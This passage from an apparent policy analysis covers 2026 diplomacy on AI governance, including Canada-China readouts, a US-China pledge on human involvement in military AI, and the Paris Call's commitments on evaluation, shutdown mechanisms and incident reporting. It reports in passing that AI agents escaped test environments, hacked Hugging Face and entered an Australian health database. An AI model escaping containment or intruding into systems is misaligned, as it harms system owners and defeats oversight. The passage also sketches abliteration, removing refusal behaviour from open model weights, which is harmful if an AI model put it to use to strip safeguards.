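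The measures announced in that release don't include AI, and Castillo's report doesn't mention it. The release does include an arrangement for financial officials that resembles what Carney wants for AI. Canada and China hold a regular Economic and Financial Strategic Dialogue, and Carney endorsed the results of its second round, which cover practical cooperation between the two countries' financial regulators and monetary authorities, so bank supervisors in Ottawa and Beijing have an established way to work together.

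### How the two readouts describe AI

Ottawa covered AI in a separate readout, which EconoTimes summarised in *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone posted Beijing's readout on its website as *President Xi Jinping Meets with Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney* (2026).

| Point | Canadian readout, as summarised by EconoTimes | Chinese readout |
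|---|---|---|
| AI's potential and risks | Both leaders recognised them | No mention |
| Safe and responsible development | Both leaders backed it, through international cooperation and dialogue | No mention |
| Global AI governance | The two would strengthen cooperation on it | Xi wanted a "more just and equitable global governance system", without reference to AI |
| AI as a field for the two countries to work on | Not in the summary | Carney listed it between agricultural products and tourism |
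| Body responsible | None | None |
| Timetable | None | None |

EconoTimes paraphrases the Canadian text, so the original verbs may be a little stronger or weaker than these. Paraphrasing is less likely to explain the missing details, because EconoTimes reported that the readout identified neither a coordinating body nor a timetable. The leaders could be precise on other subjects, as the figures for frozen pork show.

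The two texts don't contradict each other, but they present AI quite differently. In the Canadian version, both leaders treat AI as something that needs international oversight. In the Chinese one, only Carney brings it up, in a list of mostly commercial areas where Canada would like more cooperation. Xi made four proposals for the relationship, and the closest he came to AI was mentioning the "digital economy" along with e-commerce and the green economy. Xinhua's *Xi says improvement, development of China-Canada relations right choice* (2026) gives the same account, but Xinhua is a state agency, so its report isn't independent confirmation.

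Most likely, Carney raised AI governance, Xi agreed in general terms, and each government then wrote down what it cared about. In July, Xi opened a conference in Shanghai with four observations on AI, including that it must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Two days after seeing Carney, he pressed Trump on AI safety. Beijing may still have left AI governance out of its account because it did not consider Canada an important partner on the issue, or just because its officials had prepared a text about trade and saw no need to change it.

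Carney made some progress compared with September. In its readout from Saint-Pierre, Ottawa said that leading AI nations must collaborate, but did not name China. Two months later, Ottawa stated that it would work with Beijing on governing AI. Neither the Chinese readout nor EconoTimes' summary of the Canadian one mentions a group of four countries or a technology stability body.

### Carney's warning on 18 November

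Carney spoke more forcefully the next day. According to Euronews, he listed four kinds of risk from unregulated AI: economic, biohazard, democratic and human dignity. He also said it was "past time" to develop frameworks for governing the technology, according to EconoTimes, which cited The Guardian.

The biohazard risk is the easiest of the four to interpret, and presumably refers to AI that helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, which Amodei had asked governments to ban when he spoke at the Security Council. The economic risk could be mass unemployment, a financial crisis or the dependence on foreign suppliers that Carney complained about in June. Threats to democracy might include faked election material or too much power in the hands of a few companies. Human dignity is a familiar idea in law and ethics, but it is hard to see how anyone would test a model for it.

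The list, as Euronews gives it, omits military use and loss of human control, even though loss of control was central to the Call that Carney signed in September. Carney may have covered both elsewhere in his remarks, or he may have wanted to keep to dangers that an audience of Asia-Pacific leaders and executives would recognise.

It is not entirely clear at which event Carney gave the warning. He addressed the APEC CEO Summit, a business gathering alongside the leaders' meeting, on the same day. In Xinhua's report on that speech, *"Openness, innovation, and cooperation" crucial to Asia-Pacific development, says Canadian PM* (2026), he mentions AI only as one of several fields, along with supply chains, energy and food security, in which the region's economies had deepened their cooperation. The report does not include the warning, so either Xinhua left it out or Carney gave it on another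 occasion that day.

According to AFP, as relayed by EconoTimes, Carney proposed in November that governments could start cooperating by developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from AI incidents. This gave officials two tasks to discuss, whereas on Saint-Pierre in September he had only asked the leading countries to "join forces" for proper regulation. But AFP did not report who would organise the work or how countries would take part, and Carney was less specific about who would be involved than in September, when he had named four governments.

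Monitoring could take several forms, which differ a lot in how much companies and governments would have to reveal. A government could watch for harm from AI systems already in use, much as health agencies track the side effects of medicines. This requires reports from users and companies but no access to the model. A more demanding form would track what frontier labs are building, for example by requiring them to declare very large training runs. The American and Chinese governments would probably accept the first far sooner than the second.

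Sharing lessons is also a smaller request than incident reporting, at least if governments can wait until an investigation is over. Aviation has the best-known system of this kind. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. The aim is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and the final report is normally public. If governments had applied the same rules to the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health database, Australia would have led the inquiry and the United States would have taken part as the country where the agent was built.

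Carney did not make the comparison with aviation himself, and it has a weakness. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a company may be the only one to know that its AI agent did something it shouldn't have. Australia, for example, did not learn of its own case until months later.

Carney also met Trump on 18 November. Richardson (2026), in *CTV News in China*, set that meeting against Canada's growing trade with China and did not mention AI. Carney had now met the leaders of both superpowers he appealed to in September, within two days. There is evidence that AI was on the agenda for his meeting with Xi, but not for his meeting with Trump.

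### The American supply-chain pact

While Carney was asking for cooperation that included China, the United States was organising other countries against risks from China. On 15 November, two days before Carney met Xi, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the United States and eight partners had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to those risks. The article does not name the partners, so it is unclear from it whether they include Canada or France.

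An AI supply network is everything a company needs to train or run a model. It includes the chips that TSMC makes and the ASML machines that TSMC needs to make them. China has a strong position near the start of the process because it refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that chipmaking equipment and many other machines require. It could hurt American AI companies by restricting exports of these metals. The US government also worries about advanced chips, or the knowledge of how to make them, reaching China despite export controls.

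Beijing had already objected to arrangements like this. In his July speech, Xi asked all sides to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Fu made a similar complaint about "small circles" when he spoke at the Security Council in September. Both men spoke before the pact, so their remarks indicate China's general attitude rather than its response to this agreement.

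On Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The restrictions extend to chips in data centres outside China where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. This closes off an important way for Chinese companies to use chips they can't import.

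A government can keep its chips from another country and still agree with that country on safety rules. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while each restricted what the other could buy. But new restrictions in the week of the summit gave Beijing another reason to be suspicious of American safety proposals, which did not help Carney. Canada, which wants Washington's trust on chips and Beijing's trust on governance, may also find that each asks it to give up something the other values.

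### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year, with AI on the agenda. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi also asked that the two countries address AI security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

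Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the clearest account of what Trump and Xi agreed when he spoke to CNBC on Friday after returning from China. He said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Like others in the administration, he called the technology "super intelligence", or SI.

Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but in the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later spoke of launching a "major military operation". Some warships already carry guns that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The agreement would require a human in that process if it covers any military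 decision, but not if it covers only major operations. The two leaders probably had the narrower meaning in mind, since neither country is likely to give up defences of this kind.

"Involved" is also a loose word. It could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour or one who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds. Reuters mentions "other safeguards" in the agreement, but Bessent gave no details of them or of how either side could check that the other was complying.

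The agreement goes further than one from November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would also cover major conventional operations. But it is one American official's description of a conversation between Trump and Xi, and after their September summit the two governments gave different accounts even of what they had decided to call AI.

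BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a short item on a financial news site, describes the outcome as an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This may be a broader commitment or another name for the military commitment and its unspecified safeguards. The item also reports Trump saying that he and Xi talked about superintelligence with great interest but did not go into how to define it. By Trump's account, they had not resolved the disagreement over the word by November.

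Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect the military agreement. He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. He thought China was probably many years behind in chips. The H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence, though it is not Nvidia's best, and they had ordered few of them. His remarks suggest that the US government will discuss particular dangers with Beijing but does not intend to slow down or share its technology.

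### Is there a working channel?

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Washington in September to talk about AI incidents. Analysts thought the new channel might prove the summit's most consequential result, ahead of the extended tariff truce and a Chinese promise to buy American coal, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). The two governments had planned a first dialogue on AI for November.

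The channel exists on paper, but there is no clear evidence that either side has used it, and Bessent did not mention it in the remarks that Reuters reported. Its first real test will probably be an incident that one government would prefer not to disclose.

Sharing lessons, as Carney suggested, could complement such a channel, which is open only to Washington and Beijing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Canada and France are also G20 members. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and, EconoTimes reports, plans to make AI central to its year and seek shared principles and standards.

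## What did Canada and France agree with other governments and companies?

Eight days before Carney met Xi in Shenzhen, Canada and France signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with four other governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories. They promised to test frontier models in comparable ways, let outsiders check developers' work and warn one another when something goes wrong. But they set no deadlines or penalties, and neither the United States nor China signed.

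### The declaration of 2024

Macron and Justin Trudeau, Carney's predecessor, had already issued a joint declaration on AI in Ottawa on 26 September 2024. Its subjects included research, computing power, disinformation and the use of French in AI, according to the Government of Canada (2024). Its firmest commitment was a joint call for research projects, with money from public funders in both countries. The two leaders also wanted their countries' AI rules to converge, and expected Canada's planned AI Safety Institute and France's planned national centre for AI evaluation to study the safety of advanced systems.

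No company signed that declaration, and the two leaders did not mention incident reporting or loss of control over a model. Both subjects were near the top of the agenda by November 2026, by which time AI agents had broken into a developers' platform and a government database.

### The meeting on 9 November

Three days before the meeting, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited AI practitioners, researchers and industrialists to the Élysée, the French presidential palace. According to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), the participants also included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, sent representatives.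 Seven AI companies took part, and their leaders included Altman, Amodei and Mistral's Arthur Mensch. The Élysée presented the meeting as a continuation of the G7 session with AI companies at Évian.

Around 50 people joined, some in Paris and others by video. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Macron overstated the result when he wrote on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone, since Bessent had taken part and the United States did not sign.

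### Who signed

The Paris Call remains open to new endorsements, and two official lists of signatories already differ. One accompanies the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the other is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day.

| | Canadian list | Dutch list |
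|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

The three extra governments may have signed overnight, or a Dutch official may have copied the guest list by mistake, since the nine governments on the Dutch list are the ones whose leaders attended the meeting. The companies don't fit the guest list explanation, because the Dutch list includes Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia, which were not among the seven companies at the meeting, and leaves out Sakana AI, which was.

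The Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) does not mention a signature, but Downing Street published it more than an hour before Ottawa posted the declaration, so it doesn't establish whether Britain signed. Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November. Six governments certainly signed, but the only evidence that the other three did is one official list.

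The companies include frontier labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs in Germany, known for image generators, and Synthesia in London, known for videos with artificial presenters. The civil society signatories are Bengio's LawZero, two other AI safety organisations, and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute.

### What they promised

The signatories grouped their promises under three commitments, which cover evaluation, responsibility and early warning. A government that "recognises the need" for something has promised less than one that "commits" to it. The Dutch version has the full text.

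| Commitment | Who | Promise | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Everyone | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Committed |
| Evaluation | Everyone | Publish findings that are not sensitive and create a public repository | Agree |
| Responsibility | Everyone | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Commit |
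| Responsibility | Governments | Clarify in law who is responsible for large-scale damage | Recognise the need |
| Responsibility | Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Commit |
| Responsibility | Developers | Support independent evaluation, where appropriate | Commit |
| Responsibility | Developers | Have mechanisms to shut models down | Commit |
| Early warning | Everyone | Share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems | Committed |
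| Early warning | Everyone | Classify incidents in the same way and share news of serious ones promptly | Recognise the value |
| Early warning | Governments | Offer whistleblowers secure, confidential channels | Commit |

None of these promises has a deadline. The signatories did not create a secretariat, schedule a review or name anyone to receive complaints, so a signatory that breaks a promise risks only embarrassment unless a national law already requires the same thing.

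### A common framework for evaluation

Evaluators test models in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Suppose a model can complete a certain cyberattack in one attempt out of five. An institute that allows one attempt will usually see it fail, while one that allows ten will see at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both have tested the same model correctly, but a minister who reads the two reports could conclude that one model is safe and the other dangerous. Common methods and a standard format for results would prevent that.

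The signatories want the tests to concentrate on two dangers. The first is misuse, including for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is that people lose control of models that act more independently or pursue aims their developers did not intend.

Much of this work could go through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing institutes that the signatories name. The United States, but not China, was a founding member in 2024, when the network had a different name. American government testers could therefore help with common methods even though the United States did not sign the Paris Call.

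Nobody is responsible for writing the framework or running the repository, so if neither appears, no signatory will clearly be at fault. Publishing tests also creates a problem, because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. The signatories limited publication to non-sensitive findings but did not decide who judges what is sensitive.

### Responsibility and the shutdown mechanisms

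The promise of "strict compliance" is the strongest wording in the Paris Call, but its effect depends on what national authorities require. The EU's AI law applies in France, Finland and the Netherlands regardless of the Paris Call. Canada has no comparable safety standards for frontier models. The United States, which has the most authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, did not sign.

The phrase "established or recognized" lets governments adopt standards written by others, perhaps by the industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning. That would be quicker than drafting fifty sets of national rules, but it would let companies write many of the rules they have to follow.

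The commitment to third-party evaluation is weaker in the passage on developers than in the general promise. Developers will support it where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already gives outside testers some access probably wouldn't have to change what it does.

Developers also promised mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is valuable. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July escaped from testing environments, so mechanisms that worked only on public products would not have stopped them.

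BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) summarised this as a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong, but the companies promised less than that. They agreed to have the means to stop a model but did not say when they would use it, so a company could still leave a model running because customers depend on it. Switching off a model also may not undo what it has done. An agent may already have stolen passwords or started programs on other people's servers.

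The limit to models "within their control" also excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledged a related danger called abliteration, in which someone with a copy of the weights finds the pattern of internal activity that appears when the model refuses a request, then edits the weights to suppress it. The edited model keeps most of its abilities but no longer refuses. Developers agreed that this risk needs attention but promised no particular remedy. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, a goal that Mistral and Hugging Face would have had good reason to insist on.

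Governments were similarly cautious about liability. If an American company's AI agent damaged a hospital's computers in Norway, lawyers could spend years arguing over which country's courts should hear the case. The governments recognised that the law should clarify such questions to protect victims and give companies legal certainty, but none promised to introduce a bill.

### Incident reporting and early warning

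The third commitment is the closest to Carney's suggestion in China nine days later that governments monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. The signatories want companies and governments to share information among themselves and with each other. This would include warning signs as well as actual harm, so a company might report that an agent had tried to leave its test environment even if engineers stopped it.

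The Paris Call could give Canada and France warnings that the channel between Washington and Beijing does not offer them. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep to it, they will share warnings with governments other than their own. The law could still limit what the companies can tell foreigners, especially after Washington's June order on access to Anthropic's models.

The signatories of the Paris Call wrote only that information should be "timely". A British cybersecurity bill is much clearer and would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Australia learned months late that an OpenAI agent had entered its health database. Few people would call that timely, but the Paris Call gives Australia no right to an earlier warning, and Australia has not signed it.

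The signatories agreed only to explore whether a formal mechanism for cooperation would help and what it might cover, which is as near as they came to Carney's technology stability body. Governments made a firmer promise to whistleblowers, committing to offer channels that people could use without fear of retaliation. Although a confidential mailbox is easy to set up, stopping an employer from dismissing someone for using it requires a law. The governments did not say whether their existing laws are adequate.

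### The missing word

The official texts differ by one word that could matter politically. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as the results that governments and companies urgently need. The Canadian version has the same sentence without "verification", while the Dutch version includes it.

Verification means checking that others are doing what they promised, and governments use the word mostly in arms control. Using it could imply that inspectors, or at least independent technical checks, should confirm a company's or country's claims. A government nervous about inspections might want the word left out.

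The most likely explanation is that Ottawa posted a slightly earlier draft. Its page first appeared at 19:40 Paris time (13:40 in Ottawa), the French text at 20:35, and the Dutch text the next morning. The text from France, the host, matches the later Dutch one. But Canadian officials changed their page nearly five hours after the Élysée published, and the word was still missing. None of the three governments has identified a final version.

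The practical difference is small. The word "verification" appears in an introductory sentence about what the participants agreed on, but not in any of the three commitments. Canada had also just signed the Call for Control, whose signatories wanted a possible new institution to enable verification, so Carney's government can hardly object to verification in principle.

### The criticism

Stanciuc reported the next day that CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, said the Paris Call was too weak. She also noted the absence of shared risk limits. Such a limit might be an agreement that no company will release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. In 2025, CeSIA helped launch an appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

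At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The promises were uneven because each company chose its own thresholds, but they did describe a situation in which a company would have to stop. The Paris Call mentions the Seoul commitments but does not turn them into a common limit.

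No signatory appears to have answered CeSIA publicly. The signatories could reasonably reply that they need common measurements to set common limits, that the evaluation framework is supposed to provide those measurements, and that fewer would have signed a stricter text. That reply would be stronger if they had set a date for the framework. BetaKit was also unsure how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how effective they could be without the United States and China.

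### Who stayed away

Of the four countries Carney named on Saint-Pierre, only Canada and France signed the Paris Call. The United States gave no known reason for not signing. Signing would have meant accepting that there was a consensus on the need for a "regulatory framework", which would have been awkward after Trump's speech to the General Assembly. But Bessent's presence suggests that the administration wanted to hear the discussion. China is not on the Élysée's list of participants, and it is unclear whether Macron invited it.

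Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and every Chinese developer are also missing from the agreement. The three American companies and the Chinese developer Zhipu have made similar promises before, in the Seoul commitments. Among the Western companies, Google's absence matters most because its Gemini models compete directly with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A competitor outside the agreement can release a model faster if it skips tests that the signatories run.

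The lack of Chinese signatures especially weakens the passage on open-weight models, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have released many of the strongest ones.

Some of the absentees may join later. Macron used the same name in November 2018 for the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. The United States declined to sign it under Trump but joined three years later under Biden, and China never joined. The cyberspace text was also voluntary, and governments continued hacking after it was issued.

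### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, said in September that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global deal on AI, and he presented the country as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. At the meeting with Macron on 9 November, he offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda.

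Burnham gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, on 30 November. He wants governments to agree on four guardrails:

- people can intervene when AI goes wrong;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
- independent evaluators check that models are safe;
- safeguards prevent misuse.

This is very close to the Paris Call, and no group of governments has agreed to it yet. The AI Security Institute is due to propose standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, so other governments would have about two weeks to consider them.

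The main advantage of the G20 is that the United States and China are members. But the group works by consensus, so either could block a text. EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) contrasts the British plan with the White House's opposition to global governance of AI. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico article, lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and the tight timetable as further obstacles.

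Burnham wants the international agreement before he introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could spare companies from having to reconcile a new British law with a global standard soon afterwards. But if the G20 talks fail, Britain will have gone a year with neither a law nor an agreement. The latest budget included £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. With more money the institute can run more tests, but without a law it will still depend largely on developers to give it access.

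### The call in Barbados

Separately, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in Barbados on 23 November for governments to have a framework for managing AI's risks in place within a year. He had asked for such a framework at the General Assembly in September. The signatories in Paris set themselves no deadline. Guterres's deadline would fall in November 2027, towards the end of Britain's G20 presidency. He leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it.
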